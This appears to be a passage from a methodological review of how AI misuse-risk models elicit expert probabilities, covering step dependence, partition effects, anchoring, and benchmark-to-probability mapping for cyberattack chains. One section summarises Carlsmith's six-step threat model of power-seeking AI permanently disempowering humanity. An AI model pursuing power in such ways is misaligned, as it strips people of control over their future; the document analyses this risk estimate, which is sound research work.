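All these scores reflect an advantage that InterBeta would not have in a real elicitation. The researchers had the complete tables, so a computer could search for the weights that reproduced them best. In a real elicitation, an expert has to state the weights herself, and Blomaard and colleagues know of no structured protocol for asking her. The tests also treat the experts' own tables as the truth, so they measure how closely a method can reproduce an expert's judgement without checking whether that judgement was right.

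Modellers often propose to fill the table by a rule and let the experts correct it. Barons and colleagues report that when Hassall and colleagues built such a tool in 2019, users made few changes to the table. Some were short of time, and others had no strong views about the relationships. A modeller who takes the lack of changes for agreement is counting the rule's output as expert opinion. A better check would be to ask the experts for two or three of the interpolated rows before showing them the filled table.

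### A network for phishing

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in Berkeley, sketches a Bayesian network for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to make people open malicious links or files. The network's final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. That node's ancestors include attackers' advantages, such as an AI system's command of language, and defences, such as email filters.

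They offer the network as an illustration and discuss how researchers could fill its tables. Possible sources include tests of AI systems, reports on attackers' methods, studies of employees and, where data are scarce, structured elicitation. They conclude that there is still no standard way to turn test results into probabilities, and they expect supplying the numbers to take more work than any other part.

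Some of the evidence they collect shows why the choice of rule matters here. In a 2024 experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in automated, personalised phishing emails, compared with 12% for conventional ones. In the same study, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of phishing emails. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a filter stops 97% of both kinds and that employees click on the rest at the rates in the experiment. Multiplying the two steps gives:

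| Email | Filter | Probability of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Yes | 0.4% |
| AI-written | Yes | 1.6% |
| Conventional | No | 12% |
| AI-written | No | 54% |

If a modeller asked only for the first and last rows and drew a straight line between them with equal weights, both middle rows would come out at about 27%. That is 17 times too high for an AI-written email that meets a filter. Changing the weights would not fix the table, because a straight line makes the two middle rows add up to the same total as the outer two, about 54%, and here they add up to less than 14%. The filter nearly cancels the effect of good writing, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

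Multiplication fits this case because an employee can click only on an email that arrives. It still assumes that emails that get past the filter are no more persuasive than the others. If they are more persuasive, the two steps are dependent, and ignoring that kind of dependence can seriously distort a model. An expert would also have to judge how closely clicks in an experiment match an employee's behaviour at work, and how much the attackers' AI systems have improved since 2024.

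## Dependence between the steps of a model

Attackers who pass one step of an attack are not a random sample of those who tried it. A group that has broken into a hospital's network is probably more skilled than the average group that tries. The hospital is probably less well defended than most, and if the group used an AI system, it was probably a capable one. All three factors also make the next step more likely to succeed. A model that ignores this dependence can be badly wrong even when each of its step probabilities is correct as an average over all attackers.

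### Skilled and unskilled attackers

Suppose an attack has four steps. Half of all attempts come from skilled attackers, who pass each step with probability 0.9, and half from unskilled ones, who pass each step with probability 0.3. For any one attacker, the steps are independent. Out of 20,000 attempts, these numbers remain on average:

| Steps passed | Skilled | Unskilled | Total | Share passing the latest step |
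|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | |
| First | 9,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 60% |
| First two | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 | 75% |
| First three | 7,290 | 270 | 7,560 | 84% |
| All four | 6,561 | 81 | 6,642 | 88% |

The true chance of passing all four steps is 6,642 in 20,000, or 33.2%. Although no step is easier than the one before, the pass rate rises from step to step because the unskilled attackers drop out. Of the attackers who reach the fourth step, 96% are skilled.

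A modeller might ask about each of four steps separately ("What share of attackers can do this?") and get the answer 60% each time. Multiplying the answers gives 0.6⁴ = 13.0%, but this can be wrong even if each answer is correct. Without knowing how the successes overlap, the modeller can say only that the share of attackers who pass all four steps is between 0% (if every attacker fails at least one step) and 60% (if the same attackers pass every step).

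Some models assume that this problem does not exist. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) uses Bayesian networks to map the routes an attacker could take through a computer network. It assumes that all attackers have the same skills, and that exploiting one vulnerability does not change the chance of exploiting a similar one. In the example, that would mean giving every attacker a probability of 0.6 at every step.

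### Conditioning only on the previous step

The cyber models of Murray and colleagues do allow for dependence. They take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. For each tactic, experts estimate

P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

where sᵢ is success at the tactic, sᵢ₋₁ is success at the previous one, and B is either the AI system's score on a standard set of hacking tasks or the baseline. The model multiplies these estimates to get the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

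Suppose everyone in the four-step example uses the same AI system, so that B is fixed. An expert who takes the question literally answers 60% for the first step and 75% for each of the others. For the third step, she considers everyone who can pass the second, whether or not they passed the first. Three-quarters of that group are skilled, and 75% of the group pass the third step. The product of her four answers is 0.6 × 0.75³ = 25.3%, which is closer to the truth than 13.0% but still too low. For the fourth step, she counts only one earlier success as evidence of skill, although the attackers who reach that step have passed three.

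Her literal reading makes sense only if attackers can pass the second step after failing the first. In many attacks they can't. For example, an attacker can't reach a hospital's file server over its network without first getting into the network. When success at each step requires success at all the earlier ones, conditioning on the previous step is the same as conditioning on all of them. The expert's answers are then 60%, 75%, 84% and 88%, and their product is 33.2%.

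Murray and colleagues justify their formula by a weaker condition, that the whole attack fails if any tactic fails. The four-step example also meets this condition, and there the formula can return 25.3%. Because a failed step rules out overall success, experts don't have to estimate what happens after a failure, so four steps need four numbers instead of the 15 in a full joint distribution. But the question about each later step still has to specify that the earlier steps succeeded.

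Whether the stronger condition holds depends on the tactics. Murray and colleagues point out that their formula need not follow the order of an attack, and that attackers may use one tactic several times. An attacker can also map a hospital's network without securing a way back in after a restart. If experts are next asked about moving to other machines and are told only about the mapping, they won't know whether the attacker has that way back in.

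It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice, because it depends on how the experts read the question. An expert told that the previous tactic has succeeded may well assume that all the earlier ones did too, in which case her answer is the probability the model needs. In their general methodology, Murray and colleagues describe the estimates as conditional on the success of "previous steps", in the plural. Asking for the probability "given that all earlier steps have succeeded" would remove the ambiguity without requiring any extra estimates.

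Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, define their step probabilities in this way, so multiplying them gives the correct result however the steps depend on one another. But for one class of attackers, they take the values from Murray and colleagues' ransomware model, which uses a narrower condition. They also say that they neglect correlation between steps, though values that met their definition would already include it.

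Conditioning on B accounts for one shared cause, the AI system's capability, to the extent that the score measures it. Murray and colleagues also fix the type of attacker and target in each model, which narrows the differences between attempts. The skill of criminal groups of the same type with the same AI system can still vary a good deal, as can the strength of hospitals' defences.

Treating every tactic as either a success or a failure also loses information. An attacker may get in but leave traces that make later detection more likely. The overall probability can still be right if the experts average over entries that leave traces and entries that don't, but they have to do that in their heads.

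According to the paper, the network gives the probability of overall success but does not support arbitrary inference, such as estimating the chance of success at one tactic given success at another. For example, if a hospital discovers that attackers have failed to copy any files out, the model can't estimate how likely they still are to encrypt the files, because nobody asked the experts about attacks in which a step had failed.

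### Putting skill into the model

If the modeller knows what the steps have in common, the clearest remedy is to add it as a node and make it a parent of every step. In the example, the new node is the attacker's skill, with two states. Each step then has a probability for skilled attackers and one for unskilled attackers. The modeller multiplies the four probabilities within each group before averaging over the groups:

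0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ = 0.332

Conditioning each step on attacker skill takes nine numbers instead of four, and the new ones are hard to supply. The experts have to agree on what "skilled" means and on what share of attempts come from skilled attackers, which can differ from their share of groups if skilled groups attack more often. Lowering that share of attempts from 50% to 30% reduces the chance of passing all four steps from 33% to 20%. If weak defences also help attackers at every step, adding defences as a second two-state parent raises the count to 18 numbers, assuming that skill and defences are unrelated.

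Murray and colleagues describe common parents in their methodology but left them out of their cyber models for simplicity. This omission can distort estimates of uplift, because the errors in the baseline and AI estimates may not cancel out. If an AI system doubles unskilled attackers' chance of success at each step from 0.3 to 0.6 but doesn't help skilled attackers, the average chance at each step rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

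| How the modeller treats the steps | Baseline | With the AI system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill as a common parent | 33.2% | 39.3% | 1.2 |
| Each step given only the previous one, read literally | 25.3% | 35.6% | 1.4 |
| Each step alone | 13.0% | 31.6% | 2.4 |

Treating the steps as independent makes the AI system appear to more than double the number of successful attacks. The true increase is less than a fifth, because most successful attacks come from skilled attackers, whom the system doesn't help.

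Researchers can estimate a shared skill factor from data if they see the same people attempt several steps. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the language-model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet-only group. Only 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed all three core tasks. These were nine people in total, too few for a useful comparison.

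In a later analysis, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks in a model that gives each participant a personal skill level affecting every task. The skill level is a common parent of the tasks, with a continuous scale instead of two states. Under this model, people with language models were an estimated 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks (95% range 0.69 to 2.35), compared with a raw ratio of 0.79. The range includes both a lower chance of completion and a doubling, so the model made better use of the data but could not make up for how little there was. Modellers of cybercrime have even less data, since failed attempts are rarely recorded.

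### Joint probabilities and copulas

A modeller can also avoid the dependence between steps by asking one question about all of them, such as "Of 100 attempts, how many pass all four steps?" An expert who knows the field may have a fair idea of the answer, and she doesn't have to estimate any correlations. But the model then no longer shows which step holds attackers back or where AI helps them.

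When an attack repeats a tactic, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a single joint probability covering the whole series. For example, an attacker may have to move between machines three times, and a method that has worked once will probably work again. If the first move succeeds half the time and the next two each succeed 90% of the time, the joint probability is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 41%. Using the first move's probability for all three would give 12.5%. The experts have to judge for themselves how many moves there will be and how much easier the later ones become, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge may make the estimates worse.

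A modeller who suspects a connection between steps but can't name its cause can represent it with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution without changing any of them. In a Gaussian copula, each attempt has a hidden score for each step, drawn from a bell curve, and the attempt passes a step if its score is in the top 60%. The modeller then sets how strongly the scores correlate. In the four-step example, any two steps both succeed in 45% of attempts, and a correlation of 0.56 between each pair of scores reproduces this.

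Few experts could say that a correlation is 0.56, but they may be able to say that of 100 attackers who pass one step, 75 would pass another. The modeller can calculate the correlation from that, but also has to choose the type of copula, usually without data. The Gaussian copula with these correlations gives a probability of about 31% for passing all four steps, not 33.2%, even though it exactly matches the probabilities for every single step and every pair.

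The number of pairs also grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues calculate that five quantities have 10 pairwise correlations and ten quantities have 45. Murray and colleagues' ransomware model has ten quantities, and experts may have to estimate each one at five levels of AI capability. If the correlations also changed with capability, there would be 225. Jackson and colleagues think that most current models assume independence without good reason. They also warn that the correlations may be too uncertain to be worth including, which they take as an argument for models with fewer quantities.

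Copulas can also link an expert's uncertainty about different steps. As Jackson and colleagues note, AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a system good at writing malicious code is probably also good at evading detection. An expert who underestimates a system at one step will probably underestimate it at the next. In the hospital model, suppose the second step's probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, and the third step's is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. If the two vary independently, expected harm is $6 million a year, and there is a one in four chance that both are high, in which case harm averages $13.5 million a year. If they are always high or low together, the chance that both are high is one in two, and expected harm is $7.5 million a year.

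### Success and the number of attempts

The same problem arises between the chance of success and the number of attempts. A crime that works more often should attract more criminals, but Murray and colleagues say they do not measure how the number of actors varies with the probability of success. Anterola and colleagues also treat the volume of attacks and their success rate as separate factors.

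Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be of little use or very useful to the hospital attackers. If it is of little use, they make 50 attempts a year, each with a 4% chance of success. If it is very useful, they make 150 attempts, each with a 12% chance. The averages are 100 attempts and an 8% chance, and multiplying them gives eight successful attacks a year. The correct expected number is 10, the average of 2 successful attacks in the first case and 18 in the second. The difference of two attacks is the covariance between the number of attempts and the chance of success, and it adds $6 million to the expected annual harm.

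The error can also go the other way, because the newcomers may be worse at the crime than those already committing it. In the four-step example, suppose an AI system attracts another 20,000 attempts, all by unskilled attackers, without making anyone more skilled. A modeller who doubles the attempts and keeps the success rate at 33.2% expects 13,284 successes, but the newcomers add only 162 to the original 6,642, for a total of 6,804.

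The modeller can avoid this second error by estimating attempts and success separately for skilled and unskilled attackers, then adding up the results. To capture how a higher chance of success attracts more attempts, the modeller can make the chance of success a parent of the number of attempts, and experts then have to estimate how many more attempts each level of success would bring. But hospitals that suffer more attacks will improve their defences, which lowers the chance of success. A Bayesian network can represent this loop only if the modeller divides time into periods and gives each period its own nodes, which multiplies the number of estimates experts have to supply.

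## How the layout of a model changes experts' answers

The probability experts give an event changes when a modeller splits it into smaller events or groups it with others, though ideally only the amount of work would change. An expert can give one number when she sees two categories and another when she sees five, without having learned anything new.

### The car that wouldn't start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people respond to these diagrams, using the example of a car that fails to start.

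A later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the details. One group saw a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Other groups saw a tree with three of the named branches removed and were warned that the remaining branches probably didn't cover everything. If they had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have added those branches' whole share to "all other problems".

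| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students should have made "other" six times as large, but they did not quite double it and gave the rest to the three branches they could still see. The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics made 41% of the increase they should have made, against 16% for the students who saw the same tree. The comparison is rough, though, since only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and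 16 saw the pruned one. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

The experiment shows that people gave incompatible answers when they saw different trees, but not that the full tree led to the right ones, because nobody checked why cars really fail to start. The layout affected the total as well as the shares. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree thought a starting failure, whatever its cause, was less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

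AI risk models always leave out some branches. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack in their cyber taxonomies, but model only a few. They choose these to be representative, which is sensible, but an official who studies the models may well forget the rest, as the students did.

### Unpacking

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then:

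P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose an expert considers how attackers entered a hospital's network. Deceptive emails have a support of 3, out-of-date software 5, and "some other way" 2, so she gives "some other way" a probability of 2/10, or 20%. The modeller then replaces "some other way" with a stolen laptop (1.5), a supplier's account (1.5) and anything else (1). Together, these three now get 4/12, or 33%. Her estimate rises without any new information about hospitals, because she thinks of things she already knew when she sees them listed.

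In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When students instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three averages added up to 73%.

Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997), in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*, distinguish between mentioning the parts of an event and asking for a separate number for each. If event A consists of B and C, which can't both happen, then:

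s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

Mentioning the parts can raise the estimate, and judging them separately can raise it further. Similarly, in the car experiments, Fischhoff and colleagues found that presenting a branch as two branches clearly raised its perceived importance, while adding detail to it had only small effects.

Unpacking helps if the expert had forgotten something important, but it can also mislead her. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that listing atypical examples can lower an estimate, apparently because people then think of weak cases. In a risk model, uneven detail is more likely to be the problem. If the modeller lists eight ways for AI to help an attacker but groups everything the hospital does to stop him under "defences", the layout will probably raise the expert's estimate.

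### A pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, describe a different mechanism. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability, 1/n for n categories, and then adjust too little towards what they believe. The result is partition dependence, the tendency of judged probabilities to change with how the possibilities are divided into categories. If λ is the strength of the pull, then:

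judged probability = λ × 1/n + (1 − λ) × belief

Suppose an expert believes that 10% of successful attacks on hospitals cause severe damage. Her answer gives a weight of λ = 0.4 to an even split across the form's categories and 0.6 to this belief. If the form offers two categories, "severe" and "not severe", she answers 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. If it offers five levels of damage, including "severe", she answers 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14, just over half the first estimate.

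Fox and Clemen ran five studies and found the effect both for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. It was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading specialists in decision analysis, who elicit probabilities for a living, also showed it. Wording alone can produce the effect. In an example from an earlier paper by Fox and Rottenstreich, asking how likely it is that next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week suggests two possibilities, hotter or not, while asking how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication with 603 participants, mostly confirmed the original results.

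A pull towards equal shares can hardly explain all of the results of the car experiments. With four categories, an equal share is 25%, and the full tree implied 47% for the enlarged "other" branch. The students answered 14%, which is below both. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three possible explanations: that people forget what they can't see, that they are unsure which category a cause belongs to, and that they trust whoever drew the tree to have listed what matters. They found that forgetting broadly threatens such estimates and that unclear categories sometimes add to the problem. Fox and Clemen argue that these older explanations can't fully account for partition dependence, so forgetting and the pull towards equal shares probably both affect the answers.

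Each question in a chain of steps has only two categories, success and failure, so the pull is towards 0.5. In the hospital model, an expert who believes 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 would answer 0.5, 0.44 and 0.32 if λ were 0.4. This raises the model's estimate of expected harm from $6 million to $10.6 million a year. The pull also shrinks the estimated uplift. If she believes that an AI system doubles the third probability from 0.2 to 0.4, her answer rises by only 38%, from 0.32 to 0.44.

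Dividing the third step changes the result again. Suppose the attackers must gain an administrator's rights (0.8), disable the backups (0.5) and start the encryption unnoticed (0.5) to encrypt the files. These probabilities multiply to the same 0.2. The expert now answers 0.68, 0.5 and 0.5, and the product is 0.17. Her beliefs are the same, but the modeller gets 0.32 when the step is whole and 0.17 when it is divided. The λ of 0.4 is only an illustration, and for a real specialist it may be much lower.

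### Long chains and the multiple stage fallacy

The pull lowers every probability above 0.5, so it distorts the result most in long chains of likely steps. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success given the earlier ones, all ten succeed 35% of the time. With λ at 0.4, the expert answers 0.74 for each step, and the product is 5%. Even if each answer were only 10% below the correct value (0.81 instead of 0.9), the product would be nearly two-thirds too low.

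The best-known dispute over such a chain of conditional probabilities concerns Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the estimate into six steps, each conditional on all the earlier ones.

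| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Building ones that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
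| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control of its future | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Critics saw this estimate as an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and takes the small product seriously. Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying six stages at 50% each. Trump won the nomination, though one unexpected result can't prove a 2% forecast wrong. According to Yudkowsky, people who reason this way don't fully imagine the earlier stages as having happened, avoid probabilities close to 1, and leave out other routes to the same outcome.

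Multiplying the probabilities is valid because each is conditional on the earlier steps. The dispute is therefore about the estimates, and the three criticisms are not equally strong against Carlsmith's.

The criticism that he avoided high probabilities looks weak. He gave the last step 95%, which would be impossible if all his answers were pulled towards 0.5 with a strength λ above 0.1. Correcting for a pull of exactly 0.1 raises his result only from 5.1% to 5.6%, because the correction lowers the two of his six answers that are below 50%.

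The objection about conditioning is harder to dismiss. Anyone estimating the fourth step has to imagine a world in which powerful systems exist, companies badly want to deploy them, and safe ones are much harder to build. That world is far more alarming than the present one, and someone who is only assuming it may not be alarmed enough, and may therefore set the probability too low. If the fourth and fifth probabilities should have been 80% and 60%, the overall result is 9.5%. Carlsmith rightly wrote each question as a conditional one, but nobody can tell from the answers whether he fully took in the conditions. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

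Carlsmith's six steps cover one kind of catastrophe up to one date and leave out other routes to catastrophe. Readers who treat his number as an estimate of all the risk from AI are misreading it.

Carlsmith's reviewers considered the same argument, and their estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The geometric mean of the step probabilities is about 96% for an estimate of 77%, 61% for Carlsmith's own estimate, and 8% for the lowest. The shared layout did not lead the reviewers to similar estimates, but it could at least show them which steps they disagreed about.

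Builders of misuse models have to decide how finely to divide an attack into steps. Murray and colleagues see advantages in small steps because experts don't have to consider many factors at once, and a narrow step can be matched to a test of one capability. But an expert asked a broad question, such as whether a state's hackers will get into a network, can draw on what she knows of past outcomes, including methods she couldn't list. Once the modeller names specific methods, the estimate leaves out the others. Experts may also imagine a different mechanism at each small step, so that the combined estimate describes no attack that could happen.

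Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step once an expert can estimate it, and don't split it at all where records show how often the whole step succeeds. They leave out steps that help the attacker but aren't necessary, because multiplying by the probability of such a step makes the total too low. They also avoid counting the same way of failing twice. If a 30% chance of detection is already part of the entry step and an expert includes it again when judging the next one, the model multiplies by 0.7 twice and its estimate of successful attacks is 30% too low. These rules are sensible but rely on the modeller's judgement, and following them doesn't show whether another reasonable layout would have given a different result.

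### Numbers already on the page

The layout also determines which numbers experts see before they answer. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Raising an irrelevant number by 55 points therefore raised the median answer by 20 points, or 36% as much.

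Experts should consider the numbers in a risk model because they are relevant, but they may give them too much weight. Suppose an expert sees a baseline probability of 0.2 and believes that an AI system raises it to 0.4. If the baseline pulled her answer 36% of the way back, she would answer about 0.33, and the model would show an increase of about two-thirds instead of the doubling she believes in. A panel that works up from the baseline through five levels of capability could underestimate the uplift at every level.

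Murray and colleagues' reviewer objected to all three falsified estimates among his twelve, but three successes by one person are too few to support their conclusion that the process works as planned at least for cybercrime. A reviewer who catches only 40% of false estimates would still catch all three about 6% of the time, and another reviewer might be less careful. How he treated the nine genuine estimates matters just as much, because someone who objects to nearly everything will catch nearly every error. He may also have spotted the falsified reasons more easily than the falsified numbers.

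Reviewers who notice that a number is wrong may still be influenced by it. To measure that influence, the modellers could show half of a larger group of reviewers the genuine value for a step and the other half a falsified one, then ask everyone for their own estimate. If the two values were 50% and 85% and the groups' average answers were 52% and 64%, a 35-point difference in the values shown would have shifted the average answer by 12 points. With enough reviewers, the same test would show how often they catch a false value and how often they reject a genuine one.

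### Checking one layout against another

A modeller who suspects partition dependence can ask the same question in two layouts. In the example of severe damage, the expert answered 0.26 with two categories and 0.14 with five. If Fox and Clemen's account is right, these answers differ by λ × (1/2 − 1/5), so λ is 0.12/0.3 = 0.4 and the expert's belief is 0.1. Averaging the two answers gives 0.20, twice her belief, because both layouts raise her answer.

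The calculation is sensitive to small changes in her answers. If she had answered 0.16 instead of 0.14 to the version with five categories, the implied belief would be 0.14 instead of 0.10. She may also remember her earlier answer and try to be consistent with it, which would hide the effect.

Random assignment avoids that problem, since each expert sees only one layout and the modeller compares the group averages. But it needs more people than most AI panels have. If individual answers typically vary by 0.15 around their average, the modeller needs about 25 experts per layout for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12. With a panel of ten, the modeller would probably miss it. It is more realistic to run such tests as separate studies with larger groups, and modellers could then use the results when they design a form.

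For continuous quantities such as the cost of an attack, *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* explores a way to reduce the bias by subtraction. Suppose an expert believes that 60% of attacks cost under $3 million and 85% cost under $5 million. If λ is 0.4 and each threshold is a separate yes-or-no question, she answers 56% and 71%. Each answer is 60% of her belief plus 20 points, and the 20 points cancel when the analyst subtracts one answer from the other. The difference is 15 points instead of the 25 she believes, but every other such difference shrinks by the same factor, so the analyst can recover the proportions between these ranges. The method assumes that the pull towards one half is equally strong in every question, and it can't correct a step that has only one yes-or-no answer.

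Another check is to ask experts for the final probability directly as well as in decomposed form, as researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI have done for estimates of harm. With λ again at 0.4, the two approaches produce errors in different places.

| What the expert believes | Correct product | Asked directly | Multiplied from her steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 | 4% | 22% | 7% |
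| Ten steps of 0.9 | 35% | 41% | 5% |

Decomposition helps with the short chain because the probabilities of its steps are closer to the middle of the scale than their small product is. For the long chain of likely steps, the direct answer is much better. Neither method can be the standard for judging the other, and averaging the two answers would be a poor way to settle a large gap. Showing the expert both numbers and asking which she would give up is more useful. If she stands by her direct answer of 40%, at least some of her ten step probabilities must be too low. The modeller should vary the order in which experts do the two tasks, since the first answer can anchor the second.

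A residual category, such as "any other route", is the easiest safeguard to add and belongs in every list, but it achieves little by itself. In the car experiments, the students put only 30% of the required amount into it and the mechanics 49%. A leak term in a noisy-OR gate is also a residual category, so an expert who estimates it without help will probably make it too small. Slovic and colleagues give an example of the kind of cause that people leave out. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems, which the designers had meant to be independent, because their control cables ran too close together.

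Experts may estimate the residual better if they first write down some unlisted routes. Where past cases exist, the modeller can also use them to estimate it. If 6 of a region's last 50 hospital break-ins used a route that the previous year's list would have missed, 12% is a reasonable starting value for the residual. For harms that have never happened, the modeller has no cases to count and can only report how the result changes as the residual grows.

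## From benchmark scores to step probabilities

To estimate uplift, experts have to imagine an attacker with an AI system, and the modeller has to state that system's capability in a form the experts can picture. Murray and colleagues use a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. They pick one task and ask experts how likely a given step of the attack is to succeed if that task is the hardest the AI system can reliably solve.

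They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. In the hospital model, an expert who puts the encryption step at 0.2 without AI might answer 0.2, 0.22, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.5. The modeller plots these answers against task difficulty and draws a curve through them. When a company releases a new system, the modeller finds the hardest task it can solve and reads the probability off the curve. For a system halfway between the third and fourth tasks, a straight line between those two answers gives 0.3. The method's main attraction is that the experts don't have to meet again for each new system.

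"Reliably" means that the system solves the task more than nine times out of ten. It also solves all the easier tasks and mostly fails at harder ones. Murray and colleagues encourage experts to infer what else such a system could do. For example, a system that can solve a puzzle about a Python program may also write better malicious code, even though solving the puzzle doesn't itself help anyone encrypt a hospital's files.

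### Choosing a benchmark and ranking its tasks

A suitable benchmark has to be hard enough that the best systems still score well below the maximum. Other researchers should accept it as a sound measure, and its tasks should resemble the steps in the risk model. Murray and colleagues exclude benchmarks that use another AI system to mark the answers, because changing the marker would make old and new scores incomparable. They also avoid collections of multiple-choice questions, since no single question means much for a real attack.

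For their cyber models, Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 tasks from "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them. The modellers generally use Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that exploit flaws in working software.

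The modellers then order the tasks by difficulty. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, which is a reasonable guide, though some tasks take a long time because they are tedious. BountyBench has no comparable measure, so the modellers have a language model rank its tasks in four ways. The model scores each task's difficulty, estimates how long a person would need, repeatedly removes the easiest task from the list, and repeatedly removes the hardest. The sum of a task's four positions determines its overall place. For example, a task that comes 3rd, 5th, 4th and 8th has a total of 20 and counts as easier than one with a total of 30. A cybersecurity expert ranks some of the tasks separately as a check.

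### A pilot on one step

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a single step. In this step, a criminal group has used a targeted email to get into a large American company's systems and must now create and install malicious software there. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers, mostly from SaferAI, chose five Cybench tasks that the fastest human teams had solved in 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes.

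Nine experts came to a two-hour online workshop, and seven stayed long enough to give estimates for all five tasks. The experts worked in two groups. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise. The researchers later excluded two experts who had misread the question.

The experts thought that the AI systems of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a system that could solve the hardest tasks, the published range is 40% to 65%. The individual answers in the paper's appendix give a less settled picture. They come from seven people, but only five of these answered for the last three tasks. The averages of their final estimates are:

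| Fastest human time | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

For the hardest task, the five final answers in the workshop were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. The published range of 40% to 65% contains none of them. In a full model, using Group B's average instead of Group A's would cut the expected harm by almost half.

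Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a system that can solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that competition puzzles are isolated problems, while writing working malware involves handling many connected ones. They also thought few criminals would know how to use an AI system well. The groups disagreed about what the benchmark measures, and more precise scores would not resolve that.

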